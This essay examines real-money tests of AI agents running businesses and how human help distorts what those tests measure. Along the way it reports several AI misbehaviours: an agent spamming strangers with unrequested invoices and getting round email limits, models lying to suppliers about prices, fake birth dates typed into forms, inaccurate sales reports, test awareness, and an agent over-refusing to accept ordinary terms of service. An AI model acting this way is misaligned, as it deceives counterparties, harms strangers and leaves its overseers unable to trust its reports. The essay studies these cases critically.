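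The publicity outlasted the business. The Hustle describes a viral success followed by a backlash, and Market Realist later wrote that the experiment didn't seem to have delivered the expected results. Suleyman proposed his $1 million test four months after Fall's first post, and said that an AI would have to do more than outline a strategy and draft copy. Information Age cited HustleGPT as an example of an AI that did only those two things.

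### The AI Village

By 2025, AI models could operate a computer themselves. Since April of that year, the non-profit Sage has run the AI Village, in which several AI agents pursue a shared goal while the public watches online. Each agent has its own cloud computer and a memory file, and the agents talk in a group chat. *The AI Village*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the organiser Adam Binksmith, explains that human visitors could originally join the chat.

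The first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it. Over 38 days, four agents raised $1,984 for Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium, according to AI Digest, Sage's website. Tekofsky writes in *Season 1 Recap* that they started out in "a shared chat room full of humans". Fundraising avoids some of the usual paperwork because a donation site can pay the charity directly, so the agents don't need a bank account.

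Selling things required more from people. On 26 June 2025, Sage told four agents to open competing online shops, and the most profitable shop would win. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the contestants, wrote in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, an account with corrections by Sage's staff, that the agents received Binksmith's details for steps where a website required human verification. Binksmith was therefore a human proxy for all four shops.

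Viewers also solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The agents quickly ran into these, and AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that two Claude models asked people in the chat to solve theirs. OpenAI's o3 got stuck in an endless series of puzzles, looking for a toy aeroplane. The viewers' help was close to a formality, but an agent couldn't open a shop on that site without it.

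A viewer called paleink gave more substantial help. Claude Opus 4 had spent over 75 minutes clicking a "Create store" button and trying other sites. Paleink worked out that the button was fine and the store's name was too long, and said so in a single chat remark. Opus went on to win the contest.

Other viewers gave bad advice for fun. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225% and that the president was subsidising Japanese bears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a squirrel shirt, and Gemini drew a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print instead of its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower.

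Partway through the contest, Sage closed the chat to humans to see what strategies the agents would adopt without human advice. Sage's staff could still step in. On the fifteenth day, Gemini was convinced that its computer was full of bugs, but a staff member called Zak found that it had mostly been clicking in the wrong places. Gemini resumed work after a full system restart.

AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) records that Binksmith ended the contest by checking the shops' accounts with Printful, the company that printed and shipped the goods, and announcing the results. Opus had made $126 from 24 orders, Sonnet $68 from eight, o3 $39 from eight and Gemini $22 from four. Someone had to check because the agents kept poor track of their sales. Opus had misread its dashboard and counted far too many orders, while Gemini had counted no sales at all. In the AI-written summary on Sage's site, Opus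 still has 40 orders and Gemini never listed a product, so the summary's smaller details, including the 75 minutes, may be wrong too.

### Less advice, more approval

Sage ran a second fundraiser around the project's first anniversary in April 2026, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The agents were newer and far more capable, but they raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) says the main reason was that people were less excited to follow along, partly because the chat was now for agents only, without humans "poking the agents and helping them out". She adds that the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities" are now visible.

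"Fully autonomous" is an exaggeration, going by AI Digest's summary of the same weeks. When the agents were celebrating having passed $232, Binksmith told them that the previous year's total was about $2,000. Tekofsky urged them to do more than post links. A viewer called Minuteandone, who presumably reached them outside the closed chat, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't. The same viewer spotted broken links, suggested that the team make a game, and complained that its automatic thank-you letters were misleading. The agents acted on this advice, and AI Digest calls Minuteandone "a one-person QA department for the entire campaign". Another person verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by posting on X, and later donated to the campaign.

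Sage had also given people a new role, approving agents' requests to contact strangers. A post by one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro, in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, mentions a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. Agents had to request approval through a special tool. A fault in the tool lost all the requests made on one day, and approvals were slow after that.

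The rule is understandable because in autumn 2025 the agents had emailed more than 50 charities about a website for checking eligibility for benefits, got no replies, and then sent over 120 emails to promote a puzzle game. The strangers they contacted hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, which was also Willison's complaint about the café in Stockholm. But a fundraiser depends heavily on contacting strangers. Sage made the 2026 agents more independent by closing the chat, which had been a source of advice, but less independent by adding the tool, which let its staff veto much of their marketing.

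The $1,474 shortfall doesn't measure what human help was worth, because an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, whose users had no money to give, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Money raised was also a poor measure of the models' ability in both years, because most of it came from people who were following the experiment. Fall's investors came from the same kind of audience.

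### Alpha Arena

Nof1, an AI research company founded by Jay Azhang, designed its trading contest so that people would finish their part before the test began. For the first season of Alpha Arena, which started on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days, Nof1 set up an account with $10,000 of real money for each of six AI models. The accounts were on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange that works with wallets, so the models did not need a bank. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* promises "zero human intervention" in the trading.

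The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall without owning it. They could use leverage of up to 20 times, which let $1,000 control a $20,000 position. At that level, a 5% move in the wrong direction would lose the whole $1,000.

Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model the latest prices, some standard indicators and the state of its account. The model could bet on a rise, bet on a fall, hold or close a position. To open a position, it had to give the size, the leverage, a short justification and an exit plan. The software then placed the order.

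In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bet on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20 times leverage and set a target of $111,000. Over nearly 16 hours, the software prompted the model 443 times, and the model chose to hold each time. When the price reached the target, the software closed the position automatically, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

Claude and three of the other five models lost money overall, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek's model gained $489. Claude lost $3,081, Grok 4 lost $4,531, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost $5,671 and GPT-5 lost $6,267. Together the six lost about 28% of their money.

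Luck had a large effect on the results over such a short period. On 27 October, a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had each doubled their money. If Nof1 had been free to stop at any time, it could have ended the contest then and reported a success, so it was important that Nof1 published the closing date while the contest was still running.

Outsiders can check this contest unusually well. Hyperliquid makes every trade public and Nof1 published the models' answers, so anyone can compare the two. The main gap in the first season was that Nof1 did not publish the system prompt, the standing instructions that all the models received.

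Those instructions contained a lot of human advice. In trial runs before the launch, the models traded too often and lost their small gains to fees. Nof1's staff then rewrote the prompt to require explicit exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions. Several models misread a list of prices when the newest came first, even with a note explaining the order, so the staff reversed the list. They also cleared up confusion between "free collateral" and "available cash". Anthropic's staff made similar fixes to Claudius's instructions, but while the shop was open.

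Every model got the same coaching, so it can't have been meant to favour one of them. It may still have suited some better than others, since Nof1 found that the models were highly sensitive to small changes in wording. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, points out that the design can't separate a model's own trading habits from those the prompt encouraged.

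The losses reflect Nof1's choices as well as the models' ability, because Nof1 made the task harder in some ways. It gave the models no news and no record of their earlier decisions, and it didn't let them add to a position once they had opened it. Azhang told Protos that language models don't handle series of numbers very well, "but that's all the context we gave them".

A follow-up, Season 1.5, ran for about two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked American technology stocks in four parallel contests, with $10,000 per model in each, or $320,000 in total. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining about 35% in the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

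In May 2026, Azhang said that giving a language model money and "just having it go" was "not a thing yet". He was judging models from late 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Season 2 had still not started in late November 2026, according to Sina. SUI Group, an investor in Nof1, announced that the company had raised $15 million. Nof1 now plans to develop its own models for Season 2, with web search and more time to reason. If they compete against other companies' models, Nof1 will have a commercial reason to set up the contest to favour its own, and readers will need to see the instructions each model received.

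### A clean human role or a broad task

Of these experiments, Alpha Arena isolates the human part best. Fall was involved in every step of HustleGPT, so nobody can tell how much of its results came from his skill and followers. The AI Village's records show many separate acts of help, but the help was uneven. Paleink rescued Opus and Zak rescued Gemini, so the ranking of the four shops partly reflects who got useful help and when. Tekofsky describes the Village as a field experiment that nobody can neatly repeat. In Nof1's Alpha Arena, the models received equal help in advance, which also let Nof1 compare eight of them under matched conditions.

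Trading allows this because an exchange requires little of its customers. It accepts any valid order with enough money behind it and fills it within seconds, and the trader on the other side doesn't care who placed it. Trading also doesn't involve reassuring a landlord or carrying a parcel.

For the same reason, trading leaves out most of what Suleyman wanted to test, such as designing a product and dealing with a factory. If a model had doubled its money on Hyperliquid, that could have been due to skill at picking trades or to luck, and it wouldn't have shown that the model could get a refund from a factory that sent the wrong goods.

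The Village's shops fall somewhere in between. Printful made and delivered the goods, so the agents dealt only with websites and customers, but they still relied on Binksmith's details, the CAPTCHA solvers and the helpdesk. Sage could have opened every Printful account in advance and then withdrawn, as Nof1 did, but that wouldn't have covered Redbubble, where o3 aimed to sell, or Moltbook, where a later Gemini aimed to promote its fundraiser. An AI free to choose how it does business will keep finding websites and suppliers that the organiser hasn't prepared for, and any of them may require a human.

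## How does a legal formality turn into real help?

When a supplier, bank or website requires a human, the organiser of a real-money test provides one. Her formal role is only to lend a name, but she can refuse to sign, and she may notice mistakes that the AI misses. Other people also trust her in a way they don't yet trust software. Because she or her employer is liable for what the AI does, she has a good reason to step in.

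### What comes with the name

A human proxy's signature can filter out bad orders once the proxy is free to refuse. Anthropic, for example, gave its AI shopkeeper Claudius no way to pay, so a person had to make every purchase and could turn any of them down. Suppose an AI proposes ten orders, of which nine would each earn $100 and the tenth would lose $2,000. If its human proxy signs everything, the business loses $1,100. If she refuses the tenth, it makes $900. She can do this without thinking of any good orders herself, and perhaps without knowing much about the trade, because it is much easier to recognise a terrible order than to come up with a good one.

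The human's name also carries a reputation. In *Principals*, D'Souza (2026) argues that people judge an agent by whoever it represents, just as someone emailed by an assistant looks at whose assistant it is. D'Souza founded Boardy, an AI company, and wants AIs that can take responsibility themselves, so he has an interest in presenting the current arrangement as a problem. But Mona, the AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, seems to have reasoned similarly when it wrote to licensing officials under employees' names to get faster replies.

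A good reputation can be worth a lot of money to a small business. A wholesaler who knows Maria, the researcher whose company holds the bank account for her AI's shop, may let her pay 30 days after delivery. If the shop orders $5,000 of stock a month, that is roughly an interest-free loan of $5,000. A company nobody has heard of would have to find that money in cash. Maria's reputation can help the shop even if she never vetoes an order, because wholesalers can still look her up. Mona borrowed on a smaller scale, by asking the baristas to buy supplies on their way to work with their own credit cards.

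People who sign the papers often make large decisions before the AI starts. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease on their San Francisco boutique before explaining the task to Luna, its AI manager, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. So Luna had no say in the street or the rent. Skyfall AI has now bought three online businesses for its software to run. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue grew 127.7% at one of them, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. Because the same AI runs both, much of the gap probably comes from the businesses themselves, which Skyfall picked.

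Even a question can steer an AI. Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its own attendance rules and assess a worker who kept arriving late, and the worker lost the job. Luna first recommended only a formal warning, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. It moved to dismissal after "further guidance from the company", according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. An AI may be easier to steer this way than a human manager. Anthropic suspects that training its models to be helpful made them run the shop like a friend who just wants to be nice, and such a model may treat a question as a hint.

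Andon Labs openly acknowledged its part in the dismissal. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as saying "we had to remind her to act". But the summary in OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the AI fired the worker. The entry mentions human involvement only when it explains why the case counts as an incident.

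Staff also fix mistakes before they cost money. Mona missed ordering deadlines with the café's main wholesaler five times and had to place emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. PYMNTS reports that one order arrived at 5 a.m. and a barista had to come in on his day off. His trip presumably saved the café some sales, but nobody could tell that from the sales figures.

### The signer is liable

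In August 2026, Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments on AI agents in business, gave seven AI models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how one of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, nicknamed Quinn, sent unsolicited emails to the owners of public software projects, offering to audit their work. When email providers limited its messages, Quinn switched to invoices from the payment company Stripe, because Stripe emails each invoice itself. It sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. After people complained about spam, staff stopped the run and voided every invoice.

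They probably had no alternative. If a stranger had paid and then complained of fraud, Bottleneck Labs, unlike Quinn, could have owed a refund or appeared in court.

The main problem with having a human only sign is that a prudent person who is liable for a business will monitor it and stop it before it does something she would have to answer for. Once she does that, the result is partly hers. Not monitoring it would give a cleaner test of the AI, but she would be accepting liability for acts that nobody had checked, and other people might get hurt.

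The argument is much stronger for acts that break the law or harm outsiders than for ordinary business losses, which an organiser can treat as a cost of the research. People in the experiments so far have mostly acted in line with this distinction. Andon Labs let Luna's shop run at a loss, and Anthropic let Claudius sell metal cubes at a loss. Bottleneck Labs let another agent sleep for more than 40 of its 72 hours, but stepped in over the invoices. A colleague also spoke up when Claudius and its AI boss were about to agree an illegal contract for onions. MENA Startup Digest reports that Andon Labs staff checked the legal and ethical implications of dismissing Luna's worker before going ahead.

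We can probably learn more from these tests about whether an AI wastes money than about whether it would have stayed within the law if left alone. Stopping an illegal act also changes the AI's profit, sometimes for the worse. If a few of the 50 strangers had paid, Quinn would have had some revenue instead of none, at least until they asked for refunds.

### Would a cap on losses solve this?

An organiser can try to avoid choosing between supervision and recklessness by limiting the possible loss to an amount they can afford. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a simple version. A human set up the accounts, gave an AI called Tally a prepaid card with $100 on it and stepped back. Tally has 60 days to earn $10,000. If it wastes the whole budget, its owner loses only $100, so she has little reason to check every purchase.

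A prepaid card limits what the AI can spend, but not what its owner can owe. Quinn had only $300, but even an AI with no money can promise a customer a refund, copy a photograph without permission or libel a competitor. Maria's limited liability company wouldn't normally protect her from claims about her own carelessness. An owner who let an AI deal with the public and deliberately chose not to monitor it might struggle to convince a judge that she had been careful.

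Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* combined a cap with rules. Three AI models each thought up and ran five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and that Andon Labs allowed no human help after the launch on 30 November 2026. The AIs had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and they could not contact people who hadn't asked to hear from them (cold outreach). All 15 businesses lost money, but the largest loss was $503 and the total was about $2,700.

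The ban on cold outreach rules out what got Bottleneck Labs into trouble, without anyone having to read the AI's emails. It also rules out a common way for new firms to find their first customers, and the 15 businesses made just 12 sales between them. Each rule is a business judgement that people supply in advance, but every model gets the same rules and readers can see them, so they are much easier to allow for than a manager's occasional hint. Such rules are probably the best compromise so far, provided that the software enforces them, because an AI may ignore an instruction, as Mona did.

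Organisers also limit their risk by keeping tests short. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol a working iPhone app and $350 to grow the business. In 24 hours the app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, and according to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the staff weren't impressed enough to let the agent continue. Hardly any business can prove itself in a day. Suleyman's proposal involves $100,000 and several months, and few people would leave an AI alone with that much of their money for that long. The tests closest to his proposal are therefore likely to have the most supervision.

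In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs advises large companies to build a "shadow copy" of themselves and let an AI run it in parallel. If the AI's decisions stay on paper, nobody is liable for them and nobody has to step in. But a shadow company has no customers, so it could show whether the AI would have ordered different stock than the human managers did, not whether anyone would have bought it.

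### When people make a capable AI fail

Human involvement can also make an AI look worse than it is. Suppose Maria's bank asks for one more document and takes three weeks to open her account. Santa Picked Up, one of the businesses in Andon Labs' latest test, launched on 30 November. The same delay would have pushed its launch to four days before Christmas. A human founder might face that delay too, but she could go to the branch and argue.

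A cautious signer will refuse some good orders as well as bad ones. An employee who signs for the company gets the blame when a strange purchase goes wrong, but probably no share of the profit when it sells out, so refusing is safer for her. After Claudius lost money on metal cubes, a sensible purchasing manager would probably have banned them. But in the project's second phase, Clothius, an AI colleague of Claudius's, made a profit on some of them.

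Blocked accounts need more care, because the AI may be at fault. Quinn got around one email provider's limit by subscribing to another service, Mailjet, which temporarily blocked it after 113 more messages. A human who sent the same messages would probably have been blocked too, so this can fairly count against Quinn. But if a bank locked an AI's account just because software was logging in, that shouldn't count against the AI.

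OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Andon Labs' test with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. Faisal reports that it refused to accept websites' terms of service. An AI in the United States can generally accept terms on behalf of its principal, so Astra was more cautious than the law required. A human could have clicked "I agree" in a few seconds, and Astra might then have sold something, but the rules didn't allow human help. Astra also spent only $65 per business on advertising, which may be enough to explain the lack of sales.

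There is no reason to expect help and hindrance to cancel out, because a human veto helps a reckless AI most, while a slow bank most harms an AI with a good idea that it must act on quickly.

### Human founders use notaries too

A defender of these tests can point out that human founders also rely on banks, lawyers, accountants and notaries, and nobody thinks a founder failed to build her own company because a notary stamped the lease. On this view, it would be unfair to mark an AI down for a formality that every founder has to go through.

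This is right for real formalities. If Maria only shows her passport, the AI should get full credit for the shop. But the comparison doesn't excuse everything a proxy does. A useful check is whether the helper would have done the same for any client.

A notary passes this test because she checks the passport of whoever comes in, charges the usual fee and has no opinion on whether the business is a good idea. A bank clerk who opens an account also passes. Andon Labs' reminder to Luna fails, because no outside firm would review a shop's staff records and prompt the manager to reconsider a particular worker unless someone had hired it to. The lease guarantee fails too. A landlord may well accept one from a parent company, but a stranger would want a fee to guarantee three years' rent for a shop run by software, and might refuse altogether.

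The baristas are in between. Any sensible barista would tell their boss that eggs explode in a high-speed oven, and a human café owner would benefit from that warning just as Mona did, but fewer baristas would buy the café's supplies on their own credit cards.

A lawyer will tell any client that onion futures are illegal, but the client has to think of asking her and then pay her bill. Claudius got that advice free from a colleague without asking. So besides being available to other clients, advice should be something the AI had to look for and pay for with the business's money.

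Asking for help can count against a human manager. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) presents an economic model of a chief executive who finds a problem and must decide whether to deal with it alone or bring in the board. If she asks for help, the board is more likely to replace her because it takes the request as a sign of weak ability, so she has a reason to solve what she can by herself. Claudius did not have this reason to avoid asking, since it was not going to be replaced for asking too many questions.

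The defender can still reply that many human founders get help no stranger would give them, such as a loan from their parents or a friend who checks the contract. That is true, and it is also why we are less impressed by a founder from a rich family. Investors mainly want to know whether the company will do well, so they don't much care where the help came from if it will continue. But a real-money test is supposed to measure the AI, so the source of the help matters a great deal.

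### One café, two headlines

In May 2026, two publications reported on Mona's first weeks at the café in Stockholm. PYMNTS ran the headline "Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed". The headline of Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, ended "and It's Inexorably Driving It Out of Business".

"Boomed" overstates the café's sales. It took in about $4,659 in its first two weeks, or roughly $330 a day, which isn't much for a place with two baristas. Some of that probably had little to do with coffee. One customer prepaid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes these deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. Mona deserves credit for negotiating at least the larger one, but the startup was presumably paying to be part of a well-known experiment.

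The word "inexorably" is worse. The 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves would cost far less than $16,000, but Landymore blames needless supplies for the loss of about that much, over three quarters of the budget. PYMNTS lists a $13,000 deposit among the first items on Mona's task list. If Mona paid it from the café's budget, it would explain most of the spending, and the café might eventually get the money back.

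The human help makes either reading even easier to support. A believer can credit Mona with the sales and blame the losses on premises that people chose before Mona started, while a sceptic can attribute the sales to publicity and patient baristas and blame Mona for the deposit. To judge between them, a reader would need to know who paid the deposit, what the barista's 5 a.m. shift cost, and whether customers kept coming after the reporters left.

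## How have test designers limited and counted human help?

Most designers of real-money tests have tried to limit human help in advance, but few have counted it properly afterwards. Designers have used six kinds of limit, often two or three at once. Only simulation covers all five kinds of human help equally well, and it has its own drawbacks.

| Limit | Formality | Physical labour | Approval | Advice | Rescue from a mistake |
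|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted acts | Allowed | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Usually barred |
| Help only on the AI's written request | On request | On request | Unaffected | On request | Barred unless the AI asks |
| A charge for labour | Usually free | Charged | Free | Often free | Free |
| Approval above a spending threshold | Unaffected | Unaffected | Large purchases only | Unaffected | Unaffected |
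| Set-up finished before the start | Done in advance | Barred | Barred | Only in the instructions | Barred |
| Simulation | Not needed | Done by software | None | Only in the instructions | None |

### Limits on what people may do

Suleyman's test lists what humans may do, but one permitted act is to "approve various points", so an organiser could approve every purchase and stay within the rules.

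Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a stricter version of Suleyman's test. Its question *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln starting* asks whether an AI will have passed by August 2026. The AI's owners may do anything that the law requires a human to do. The AI may also hire people or use volunteers, but it has to be "the final decision-maker". For instance, it can hire a designer, but it must then judge whether the design is good enough or choose somebody else to judge. This rules out the approvals that Suleyman allows. The AI must also make a net income of $1 million, so it would have to finish with $1.1 million, though it gets 12 months instead of "a few".

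A strict reading of this rule would stop an owner from solving a CAPTCHA or logging in to send a bank transfer, because websites and banks, not the law, require a human for those steps. It would also let thousands of followers work for the AI for free. A better list of permitted acts would include any act that a counterparty refuses to accept from software, as long as the person doing it makes no business decision.

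Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* began with an even stricter rule, allowing no "direct human intervention" after the start. A reader then asked whether a human could sign contracts where the law requires it, and to what extent the AI could hire people to handle physical objects. The author replied "Yes," which permits the signatures but leaves unclear how much hiring is allowed.

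Other organisers let the AI decide when to ask for human help. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to its *Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs staff might help with ordering and physical tasks for a fee if an agent asked. Fortune later described the machine in Anthropic's office as a business that an AI ran "with no human input", although people stocked it.

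Written requests leave a record of what help the AI requested and when. The rule also keeps out uninvited hints, such as the colleague's warning to Claudius about onion futures. But the number of requests depends on what the AI refuses to do as well as what it can do. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, even though the test banned it. Google's Gemini 4 Neon looked like the most independent of the three models because it finished tasks that the others sent to a human, but it twice typed made-up birth dates into sign-up forms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do that, calling it "a false statement about identity". If Andon Labs had ranked the models by how rarely they asked for help, it would have rewarded Gemini for lying about a detail that a human proxy could have supplied honestly.

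Charging the AI for human labour makes it decide whether help is worth the money, as a human manager has to. This works only if the price is realistic and covers all help, including advice, which Claudius got free. The AI should also be charged for its own computing. If an accountant costs $100 an hour and computing is free, an AI does better by spending all night on a problem that the accountant could solve in ten minutes. Faisal points out that the losses in Make Me a Million-Bench exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs hasn't published.

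Requiring approval only for spending above a threshold, as Andon Labs does at its San Francisco boutique, protects the organiser's money and leaves small decisions to the AI. The effect depends on the size of the threshold relative to the budget. A threshold of $1,000 would be 1% of the boutique's starting budget, but the entire capital of a business in Make Me a Million-Bench. An AI could also get round it, perhaps unintentionally, by splitting a $4,500 order into five of $900.

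The bigger problem with a threshold is that the approver sees exactly the decisions that could ruin the business. An organiser can tell approvers to refuse only orders that are illegal or might hurt somebody, and to allow merely foolish ones. But an approver who badly wants to stop a foolish order can probably find a legal concern about it, so the organiser should publish each refusal with its reason.

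Test designers set the clearest boundary when they finish the set-up before the test starts, because any human act after that breaks the rules. Nof1 did this for its trading contest. Andon Labs did it for Make Me a Million-Bench by starting every business on Pion, its platform for autonomous companies, with payments, web hosting and email ready to use. But people can also make business decisions during the set-up, as they did when they chose the premises for Mona's café.

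Evaluations of whether an AI could operate outside human control generally treat identity checks as a barrier, because the AI needs a willing human or a false identity to pass them. Designers can test business skill without that barrier by leaving out the bank.

### A vending machine that doesn't exist

Suleyman thought there should probably be a pause before anyone released a system that could pass his test. A simulation is much safer because it involves no real money or customers, and nobody has to open an account for it.

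Andon Labs' Vending-Bench puts an AI in charge of a simulated vending machine. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the AI starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders from them by email and uses software tools to move the goods from a storeroom into the machine. The simulation calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

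Andon Labs added problems to the test after running real machines. Suppliers may overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries come late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the AI fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise, the score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

That balance is only a number in a program. No bank checks who the AI is, and none of its orders is legally binding. The instructions also state that the imaginary company it works for "will not provide any additional help or support". People design the simulation and write the instructions, which are the same for every model.

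Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that two early models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs of the original version, but that every model had runs that went badly wrong. A model would misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or go into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up.

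Newer models do much better. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a leaderboard of 63 models with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six-run averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The score does not include the cost of running the model, which was $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting it would cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

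Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could reach about $63,000. That is four times Astra's score. Yet Andon Labs co-founder Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the AI running the real machine in Anthropic's office. The simulated and real machines are different businesses, so both statements could be true. But staff also restocked the real machine, rewrote its procedures and talked the AI out of illegal deals, and the AI in the simulation gets no such help.

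A simulation also loses some of what makes a real-money test informative. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, having realised that it was taking a test. It remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that each product had a set price elasticity, reference price and base level of sales. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its suspicions weren't unreasonable, since Andon Labs had designed suppliers to cheat and go out of business. But it's hard to tell from the score how the model would treat a supplier it believed was real. About two weeks later, the same model made 11 of the 12 sales in Make Me a Million-Bench, where the customers were real.

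Nobody is liable for anything in a simulation either. To get a better price from a new supplier, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid its old one, cut them by about a fifth and presented the results as what it had paid. In another run it asked its supplier for a discount, didn't get it, and told a competing supplier that it already paid the discounted price. The competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had never charged it for. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

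In a real company, those emails would be the company's own false statements, and a person who read them would have good reason to stop them from being sent. A supervised business might therefore never have made some of the money in the simulated accounts.

### How California counted takeovers

Organisers who can't run a test without human help can at least count that help. Companies that test self-driving cars have done this for years, and their experience hasn't been encouraging.

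Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls this a disengagement. Cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

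The DMV warns that the reports aren't designed for comparing companies, which makes miles per disengagement a poor basis for ranking them. The reports leave out simulations and driving on private roads or in other states. Companies also don't have to report disengagements by cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer its service to the public. A company's count can therefore fall just because its cars have moved from testing to deployment.

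California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the state approved new rules on 28 April 2026. These rules drop the old count. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had to report any deactivation of the self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones, and that this "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the new rules, a takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably.

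If a driver takes over ten times in 10,000 miles, eight times as a precaution near schools and twice because a sensor has failed, the old definition counts all ten and gives a rate of one takeover per 1,000 miles. The new definition counts only the two sensor failures and gives one per 5,000.

The narrower count, which the industry asked for, no longer makes a company look bad for hiring cautious drivers, but it may miss important takeovers. If a driver stops a car from making a bad turn while every sensor is working, the takeover might not count as a response to a malfunction. Similarly, an AI that tries to spend $300,000 on unsellable stock hasn't failed in the way a sensor fails, so an organiser who counted only technical failures would leave out the human refusal that saved the company.

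In February the DMV also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on judging why the driver acted. Companies would report hard braking in tests on faster roads, defined as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The car's computer can record this automatically. A business test could similarly log every order the AI submits and every order the company places, and count any difference between the two as an intervention, however staff describe it.

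### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Maria's AI turns $100,000 into $1 million in six months by selling kitchen gadgets online. People spend 60 hours helping it, and the business pays them $100 an hour. Maria also guarantees the business's debts to a factory so that the business can pay for goods after they arrive. The business pays her $10,000, the fee an unrelated guarantor would have charged. In total, the help costs $16,000, under 2% of the $900,000 profit.

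During those 60 hours, Maria reads and refuses one order, for ice-cream makers, that would have lost the business $300,000. If she had let it through, the business would have finished with $700,000 and failed the test.

| Help | Time | Price | Effect on the final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, signatures and copying out bank transfers | 50 hours | $5,000 | The shop couldn't trade without them, but almost anyone could have done them |
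| Reading orders and approving them | 9 hours | $900 | None, if the AI would have placed them anyway |
| Reading one order and refusing it | 1 hour | $100 | $300,000 |
| Guaranteeing the debts to the factory | One signature, counted above | $10,000 | Unknown, unless the factory would say whether it would have supplied the shop without the guarantee |

Maria helped for a little over two hours a week, and five-sixths of that time went to paperwork. The refusal accounted for less than 2% of the time and less than 1% of the price. She could truthfully publish either the total hours or the total price and call the human help minor, but the AI would have failed without her.

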